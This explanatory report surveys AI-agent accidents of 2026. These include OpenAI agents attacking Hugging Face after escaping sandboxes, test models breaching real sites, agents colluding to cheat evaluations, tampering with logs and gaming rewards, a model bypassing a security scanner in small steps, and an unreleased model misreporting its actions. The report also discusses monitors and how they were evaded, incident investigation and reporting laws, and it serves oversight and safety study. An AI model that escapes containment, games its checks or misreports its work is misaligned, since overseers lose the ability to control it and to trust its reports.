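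OpenAI had warnings of this kind before its agents attacked Hugging Face. It later reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which one barrier was already gone, because earlier agents had left behind material for signing credentials. Another model found this material and used it to make itself a new administrator credential. A ranking by remaining barriers would have put that event near the top. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, though, since much of the odd behaviour in tests does not lead to an accident.

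### What an investigator needs to know

Investigators can't tell from a log entry such as "delete command refused" why the agent sent the command. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to find out, based on methods that aviation investigators use for human error. It divides the possible causes into system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next; contextual factors, which belong to the particular task and setting; and cognitive errors, which are mistakes that appear in the agent's behaviour. The term "cognitive errors" doesn't imply that an agent has a humanlike mind.

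Applied to the retailer's deleted orders, the three kinds might look like this:

| Kind of factor | What it includes | Possible finding | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software around the model | The software didn't tell the agent which database was live | System documentation, change logs |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the available information | The request was vague, and the agent had permission to write to live data | The engineer's request, tool permissions |
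| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent saw real orders but took them for test records | The agent's written reasoning, its commands |

Vague instructions and a missing label make the misunderstanding more likely, and the write permission lets it cause a loss. An investigator can therefore recommend several repairs rather than choose one cause.

Ezell and colleagues propose that every incident report identify the exact version of the AI system and the tools it used, and include logs with the sensitive parts removed. Developers and the companies that deploy agents would keep the full records in case investigators asked for them. These records would include all inputs and outputs of the model and each surrounding component, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For a serious incident, investigators might also need access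 to the model to rerun the events.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why public information isn't enough to explain why an AI system failed. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the published accounts whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for its user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Separating emails from user requests more clearly would address the first fault, but even perfect separation wouldn't fix the second.

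Many of the records investigators need are deleted quickly or never kept. At the time of the study, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to keep none. If the retailer discovered a loss only when it prepared its quarterly accounts, the log might be gone. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead investigators, because it doesn't always show the reasoning that determined the model's answer.

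The framework leaves out much of the organisation around the agent. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues describe has separate levels for poor supervision and for organisational influences such as procedures, but their list has no obvious place for a manager who cut the night shift or for backups on the wrong server. An investigator could add these, but one who only fills in the listed categories will learn more about why the agent made its mistake than about why the company couldn't recover.

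### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, from METR and Redwood Research, had records that outsiders rarely see. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that these were the contents of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. The investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, took no payment.

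OpenAI defined the incident as the events of 7 to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues also covered the period from 26 June, which let them look at how the agents' activity began as well as at the attack.

Reading all 70,000 messages and files from the board in six days would have required the investigators to read nearly 12,000 a day, or about 4,000 each. They almost certainly relied on searches, samples or software for much of the material, and could have missed behaviour that nobody thought to search for.

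Some of the evidence was also false. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, which would be about 90 if the figure applies to the whole set. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scorer would accept their cheating. Unlike most accident investigators, someone investigating AI agents can't assume that the system involved hasn't altered its own records, so a company needs to keep at least one copy of the logs where its agents can't alter it.

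The brief was also narrow. OpenAI (2026) described it as an assessment of the models' behaviour. Other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped check what the models had done inside the two companies' networks. As OpenAI described them, neither task covered OpenAI's decisions, such as why it ran the test with so many impossible exercises or how its staff handled the early warnings. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account for answers to those questions.

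OpenAI could also remove information before publication. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has.

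No AI investigator has powers comparable to those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes but can't regulate airlines. The board can subpoena evidence. It lets manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts but reaches its own conclusion about the cause. Courts can't admit its report as evidence in a damages claim, so companies have one less reason to resist a frank account.

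Despite their limited access, the investigators reached their own conclusion about the agents' main motive, which differed from OpenAI's. Their work is therefore good evidence about what the agents were trying to do, but much weaker evidence about why the company let it happen.

METR had asked for a more systematic approach soon after the attack became public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. METR called for "root cause" investigations, but the questions it proposed cover more than a single fault, including how training and the conditions of use had produced the agents' motives.

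### Patterns across many incidents

One investigation can't show which causes are common. Researchers have therefore pooled incidents from the AI Incident Database, accepting much thinner evidence on each. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, drew on more than 200 incidents that her research group, CSET, had already studied in depth. She identified six ways in which AI leads to harm, three of them intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones come closest to this subject:

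- AI failures, in which the system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased results;
- failures of human oversight, in which people don't catch the system's mistakes;
- integration harm, in which a working system does damage because of where somebody put it to use.

Human oversight failed in an English test for immigrants to Britain. The testing company used voice recognition to detect people who took the test for others, and over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two staff reviewers had to agree before the company declared a result invalid. The reviewers should have noticed that something was badly wrong with the software, but they confirmed more than half of the flagged results, and the government cancelled visas on that basis. Better software would have helped, and so would periodic checks of how often the reviewers agreed with it.

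In Chicago, gunfire detectors led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. The harm came from how the system fitted into police work, so an engineer who examined only the detectors' accuracy would not have found it.

Hoffmann tested her six categories on a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. An incident could have several mechanisms. In 48 cases she couldn't tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm. She also counted borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent, which makes accidents look somewhat more common. The sample comes from press reports, so it probably contains too few cases like Chicago's, where no single event makes the news.

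Her conclusion that harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with capability seems to contradict Williams and Yampolskiy's first claim. She supports it with many cases in which simple, single-purpose systems did serious harm. These cases show that weak systems can be dangerous, but not that stronger systems are no more dangerous, because she didn't measure capability or adjust the number of incidents for how much the systems were used. Her study also came out before the agent accidents of 2026.

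De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues asked 202 workers which traits an AI system should have for tasks they knew well. The workers chose from twelve pairs of opposites, such as "imaginative" and "practical". The researchers then used a language model to analyze press reports of 214 workplace incidents and attributed 179 of them to a mismatch with the workers' preferences.

Two human reviewers agreed closely with the model's labels on a sample of 100 incidents, so careless reading probably doesn't explain the result. But the categories are a problem. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the affected tasks, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one, which may only be another way to describe an error.

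The more specific patterns are more useful. In legal work, the most common problem was that a system was imaginative when lawyers wanted a practical one, and these cases have increased since 2022. Incidents with systems that were too fast and gave workers no explanation became less common. A law firm can use these patterns when it chooses software, even if the overall share of mismatches is too high.

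The study also attributes about 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers' design choices, though its counts, 293 of 378, come to 78%. Either figure is weak evidence that developers are to blame, because the researchers compared the workers' preferences with those of 197 American developers who had not necessarily built the systems those workers used. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't establish causes as an experiment could.

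Pooling also groups together accidents that need different fixes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes by the same driverless vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and one after it misread a stop sign. Both may appear in a database as a collision with injuries, and only the vehicle's records would show the difference.

### What companies must report

Mandatory reports could supply those records, since governments can demand information that journalists can't obtain. Current laws mostly require reports only after serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues compare what triggers a report under the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

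| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after theft of or tampering with a leading model, or after loss of control of one; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model | California's definition |
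| Near misses | Not included | Only the deception clause | Only the deception clause |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for the most advanced general-purpose models | State Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

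New York's deadline and recipient are the ones the governor's office announced when the governor signed the act in December 2025. The European deadlines in the table apply to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its main duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The public will see little of what companies report. California keeps the reports out of its public records system, but its emergency office must publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. The European act doesn't require the authorities to publish individual reports. Engineers may therefore never hear of a failure at another company that could also happen at their own, much as TWA's pilots never heard about United's near miss.

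California's deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. Whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify is debatable. Nobody died, and the agents were in a test, but OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking, not deception. The retailer's deleted orders would fall well below every threshold in the table.

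Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes what companies do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes research on American laws that require companies to tell state attorneys general about data breaches. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average where such laws applied. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. Vague or narrow reporting triggers can therefore undo much of a law's benefit.

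Gomez and colleagues suggest that some events should be reportable before anyone is hurt, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). International health rules already require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Requiring reports of every near miss would be harder to defend, because companies and officials would have to handle many more reports, and regulators could again have 2,000 warnings and no way to rank them.

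The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for a root cause analysis of serious incidents. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, asked for the chain of events, the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". The word "factors" allows for more than one cause, but it refers to what produced the outputs, while system properties such as slow oversight or a missing backup affect what happens afterward.

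Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's prescriptions and a patient dies. The model's developer could explain in detail why the agent sent the command without mentioning that the hospital had no separate copy of the prescriptions. The developer might not know this, because the hospital set up the server. To find out, a regulator could ask both the developer and the hospital what would have prevented the death even if the agent had sent the same command.

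## Conditions that recurred in the accidents of 2026, and what developers changed

A developer can fix the fault behind an accident without changing the conditions around it. This happened at OpenAI shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late June, agents used a flaw in the internal package service to make themselves administrators, and on 4 July they overloaded the service until it stopped working. By 8 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the service, cancelled the agents' credentials and tightened access. According to OpenAI's published timeline, agents got back onto the internet that same day by another route through the same service. The repair had removed one flaw, but the agents could still reach a shared service that was connected to the internet.

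Four conditions recur in the year's accidents. Test environments were connected to live systems. Developers often took weeks or months to notice what their agents had done. People who could have stepped in missed or dismissed warnings. Some of the damage was irreversible.

### One testing firm, four developers

Many of the breaches happened in tests by Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up with roughly 45 employees. The company measures how well unreleased models can hack. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes a typical test, in which Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe environment, often without internet access, and instructs it to carry out a cyberattack.

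Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) named Irregular as the partner in its first three breaches, and the fourth also happened in Irregular's tests. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a breach in Irregular's tests, and Meta disclosed one the same week. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company had declined to discuss its other clients. Six weeks later, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular had told the developers involved in late July, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

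Other accidents did not involve Irregular. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered Australian government websites were running in OpenAI's own training and tests, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the British tests itself.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single scenario, in which a model plays a malicious employee who wants data from a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name and did not notice that it matched a real web address. The environment had internet access, so in a few runs models attacked the real site.

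That explains the breaches by Opus 4.7 and the OpenAI model, but Anthropic reported that its first three cases each used a different fictional scenario. Mythos 5 published its malicious package because a document in its exercise mentioned software that didn't exist. When the research model couldn't reach the target in its exercise, it went looking for others, about 9,000 of them. The triggers differed, but in each case the model had an internet connection that its instructions had ruled out, so Irregular would not have solved the problem by choosing a better company name.

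The Record points out that Irregular gave no total for the incidents. It also quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who found "a lot of marketing spin" in Irregular's account.

### What the open connection doesn't explain

Constantin argues that one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing suppliers, whereas four developers losing control of four models would be a problem of capability. This is right for counting accidents, because the four developers' cases are not independent failures of containment. ComplexDiscovery also warns against confusing them with accidents in which the controls failed in other ways.

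But an open connection only explains how the models reached the internet. In July Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because its instructions had told them that they had no internet access. Anthropic later changed its mind. Its researchers restarted the models from points partway through the original runs, with altered evidence, and found that they differed:

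- Mythos 5 continued its attack when the evidence that the systems were real became stronger. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- The research model had stopped by itself in the original run, which Anthropic had taken as an encouraging sign. In most of the reruns it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

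Anthropic still believes that isolating the environments would have prevented all four breaches. But isolation would not have made the models more careful, and a model that ignores signs of real harm may do so again the next time it gets out of its environment.

The British tests support this, because agents left the exercise without any mistake in the network settings. AISI had given them internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It named the networks they could attack but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet, which it thinks may have contributed to the unsanctioned actions. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of the 141,006 runs it first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The two rates aren't comparable, because AISI also counted lesser actions such as opening accounts with outside services.

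### Closing the connections

Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor. This changes a condition, so it protects against every trigger that needs the internet, but it also makes the tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because attackers use the internet too.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Tests have no internet access by default, and testers must confirm this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet can turn out to be false,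 and the model may then conclude that whatever it finds is simulated.

Anthropic also wants testers to check that every exercise has a solution. Models in several of the accidents looked elsewhere because their task was impossible or broken. Irregular sometimes sets impossible tasks deliberately to see what a model will try. In the OpenAI training run that reinforced probing, the agents' tools were sometimes missing or broken. Axios describes one agent that was supposed to recreate a program but used a flaw to access the original, copied the answer and earned a reward.

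To test the effect of flawed training tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several released models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that flawed tasks can produce the behaviour, although training only on flawed tasks probably exaggerates the effect. Repairing the tasks therefore addresses a condition that many accidents share.

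Developers' changes have not been enough so far. In Anthropic's later imitation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on the real internet.

### The escape of 20 September

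OpenAI strengthened its own environments in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stronger sandboxes, fewer shared services and fewer standing permissions. The company designed its new network controls so that a single compromised task or service could not give a model internet access.

On 20 September, a month after OpenAI had set out to close routes from training environments to the internet, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports. The company had only started to introduce the new requirements in August, so the training run may not yet have had all of them.

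OpenAI then barred internet access from this training entirely. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, calls this "building an offline world". Before training resumed on 1 October, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. According to results quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used badly configured services and previously unknown software flaws to break out, move from one system to another and connect to the internet. Agents on tasks that should have been separate also contacted each other.

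OpenAI fixed the problems that had been found and concluded that there was no remaining route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that a monitor would detect, perhaps too late.

The October measures still address the condition more directly than the August ones, because OpenAI searched for routes that no accident had yet revealed instead of closing only the one revealed by the last accident. But outsiders can't easily confirm the result. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

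### How long the accidents went unnoticed

The delays between an accident, its discovery and its disclosure ranged from days to months. Most of the dates below come from the companies' own accounts. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) gives the sequence for the Australian cases. "Found" means the developer or tester knew about the accident.

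| Models or target | Where | Happened | Found | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Irregular's tests | January | August | September |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, research model | Irregular's tests | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini | Irregular's tests | May | By late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI model | Irregular's tests | Before 29 July | By 29 July | 4 August |
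| Meta model | Irregular's tests | Before August | By late July | Early August |
| Australian government sites | OpenAI's training and tests | June (Medicare on 18 June) | Mid-August | 28 September |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's tests | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's tests | From 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI research model | OpenAI's training | 20 September | 20 September | 25 September |

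The discoveries in late July were linked. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI recognised its own agents four days later and went public on 21 July. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start checking its records on 23 July. Anthropic found three breaches the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular then told OpenAI about the breach by OpenAI's model on 29 July. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the other cases might have stayed hidden for much longer. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the breaches.

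In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, criticized Anthropic because the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The January case went undetected for even longer, about seven months. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed a batch of records from runs with internet access. The company found them only when it was collecting material for METR.

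Developers that found an accident also did not always reach the affected organisations promptly. Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations within three days, but by 30 July it had reached only two of them. OpenAI found the Australian cases in mid-August and told the agencies between 10 and 24 September. The government heard about the Medicare access 12 weeks after it happened and roughly four weeks after OpenAI knew. Victims who haven't been told don't know to change a stolen password or check what else an agent has altered.

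Anthropic has since scanned 481 million old transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of its old data, using almost 7,000 processors at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. By 26 September it had notified over 100 organisations. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company still considers Hugging Face the most severe case. OpenAI sends a notice if a model got round security controls without permission or disrupted a service, and prefers to send one when in doubt, so a notice doesn't mean that an agent reached private data.

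### Faster monitoring and its blind spots

Until the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic watched only some of their agents closely. OpenAI focused on the models its staff used and on its most advanced training runs. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but usually checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI reviewers. The company aims to alert a person within 30 minutes. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That gives a developer under commercial pressure a reason to cut back on monitoring when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

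The detection times suggest that live monitoring helps. AISI noticed unusual data transfers within three days of starting its tests and contained the activity about an hour later. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September ended on 1 October, so it must have begun on the day of the escape. These are only two cases, and nobody knows how many others the monitors missed.

Reading a model's written reasoning is a less dependable check. Anthropic tested several safeguards on the records of its first three incidents, and its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set of monitors, which check the reasoning for sabotage and recklessness after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to classify the attack as doing no real harm.

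Anthropic is not sure that Mythos 5 believed what it wrote about where it was. In follow-up questions, the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer. Studies of its internal activity weakly suggested it was less certain than its written reasoning implied. A monitor that also checks the agent's actions, such as uploading a package to a public site, doesn't have to rely on the model's account of where it is.

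Developers can weaken this check by accident. If training rewards or penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide the reasoning that matters. Anthropic tries to avoid such training but found that configuration errors had introduced it into a fraction of its runs.

Monitors can also be switched off without anyone noticing. METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that ended in April 2026. A filter that isn't running looks the same as one with nothing to block, because neither raises alarms. A company can tell the two apart by regularly sending its monitors a harmless test case they should catch.

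### Warnings that people dismissed

Alarms still depend on people responding to them correctly. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Its automated system flagged many of the flawed ones, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The reviewers' mistake is understandable because incidents are rare. Irregular found them in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Suppose the rate is exactly one in 10,000, and a monitor catches every incident but also flags 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs it will raise about 101 alarms, 100 of them false, so a reviewer who dismisses every alarm unread will be right about 99% of the time.

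Hacking tests are even harder to review, because a model that behaves as intended also looks like an attacker. According to Irregular, most existing monitors flag the legitimate attacks too. The real incidents usually came late in a run, often hundreds of steps in, after a reviewer had seen a lot of alarming but permitted activity.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automation leaves people with two tasks and also makes them unfit for both. The first is to watch a process that almost never goes wrong, which people can't concentrate on for more than about half an hour. The second is to take over when the machine fails. An abnormal process takes more skill than usual to control, but by then their skills have faded from disuse.

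Her examples came from industrial plants, but her argument fits coding agents well. An engineer who has let an agent write every database command for a year will be slower to recognise a dangerous one. The three developers who turned off approvals for their agents' commands had stopped doing the first task altogether. Such cases show how oversight fails, but not how often ordinary users approve an agent's actions without reading them.

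Even a careful reviewer can miss the danger if each request looks harmless. In July, OpenAI described a model that bypassed a security scanner through a series of steps and openly wrote that the steps were meant to do this. A person could reasonably have approved any single step, but not the result. OpenAI concluded that a model working on a long task can learn the blind spots of an approval system. The company paused internal use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

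The more promising changes alter what happens when nobody pays attention. Anthropic's new live classifier blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and only then alerts a person. OpenAI gives its on-call teams 30 minutes to establish that a serious alarm is false, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Under both rules, work is held up when a reviewer is distracted or undecided, whereas in an approval system, a reviewer who approves actions without checking them can let an accident happen.

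Neither rule helps if a reviewer confidently dismisses a real warning. Anthropic has tightened its criteria for dismissing flags on training environments. Irregular is greatly expanding its manual review, though it concedes that this isn't enough with so much data. The added manual review is probably the least reliable of these measures, because it depends on the kind of attention that Bainbridge thought people couldn't sustain.

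### What could be stopped, and what could be undone

Once people noticed an accident, they could usually stop it quickly. AISI isolated its machines within about an hour, and Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw signs of trouble. Undoing the harm was harder. Automatic security checks removed Mythos 5's malicious package from the public library after roughly an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Even after an organisation replaces stolen passwords, others may still have copies of its files.

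In response to the Australian cases, OpenAI has offered credits from a $1 billion fund called Daybreak and set up a working group that is due to make recommendations by the end of the year. This help may make up for some of the harm, but it doesn't make the files confidential again.

Developers have much more control over their own training. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and continued from an earlier saved version. This worked because Anthropic had kept that version, the training equivalent of a separate backup, and had caught the problem within days.

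#### The pauses

Anthropic's largest efforts came before the July discoveries. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy until their teams met fixed targets. Most teams had met them by early summer.

Anthropic had acted on conditions before it knew of any accident, as Williams and Yampolskiy would recommend, but it admits that the work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It had protected its own systems while models with reduced safeguards were attacking third parties from systems run by others. An engineer using the scoring method would say the list of targets was incomplete.

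After July, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations until its partners had agreed to the new practices. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some of these environments were still paused at the end of August, pending manual review or a better classifier.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. The September pause followed little more than three weeks later, and OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the pause to those disclosures, but OpenAI later attributed it to the escape. The company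 expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

A pause stops further accidents while it lasts. Afterwards, the risk depends on what the developer repaired, and the developer decides when the repairs are good enough. OpenAI judged its controls adequate to restart its largest run in August, and the escape in September suggests it was too optimistic about at least some of its training.

OpenAI has also proposed safety cases, a practice from industries such as nuclear power. In a safety case, a developer argues in writing that a system is safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each step. The people who want to go ahead then have to show that it is safe, the reverse of what happened at NASA before the Challenger launch. A safety case is much less useful if only the developer reads it. One for the August restart would have had to list every route from the training systems to the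 internet, and a critical reader could have asked which ones OpenAI had not yet closed.

Some outside experts doubt that anyone yet knows enough to write a convincing one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told The Indian Express that developers handle AI the way Marie Curie handled radium, with bare hands. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI's ability to attack computer systems, thinks firms like Irregular are necessary but need better safeguards.

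### The model OpenAI held back

In late September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) describes tests of an unreleased model, apparently Astra, that could go beyond its instructions and misreport its actions.

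OpenAI made the decision because of a property that would have made many different accidents more likely, from deleted records to break-ins. No accident with a customer had prompted it, so there was no root cause to find. The misreporting would also have made such accidents harder to correct, because a user who trusts an agent's summary has no reason to look for damage it leaves out.

Holding back a release protects customers, but the most serious accidents of 2026 happened before release, during training and testing. If OpenAI's staff keep running the model, they still depend on the company's sandboxes and monitors.

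It is also hard to say how reliable a model would have to be. If an agent stays within its scope in 99.9% of tasks, a company that runs a million tasks a day would still have 1,000 violations daily. Most of these would be a nuisance if the agent could only edit drafts in an isolated folder, but a single violation could kill someone if the agent held the password to a hospital's prescription system.
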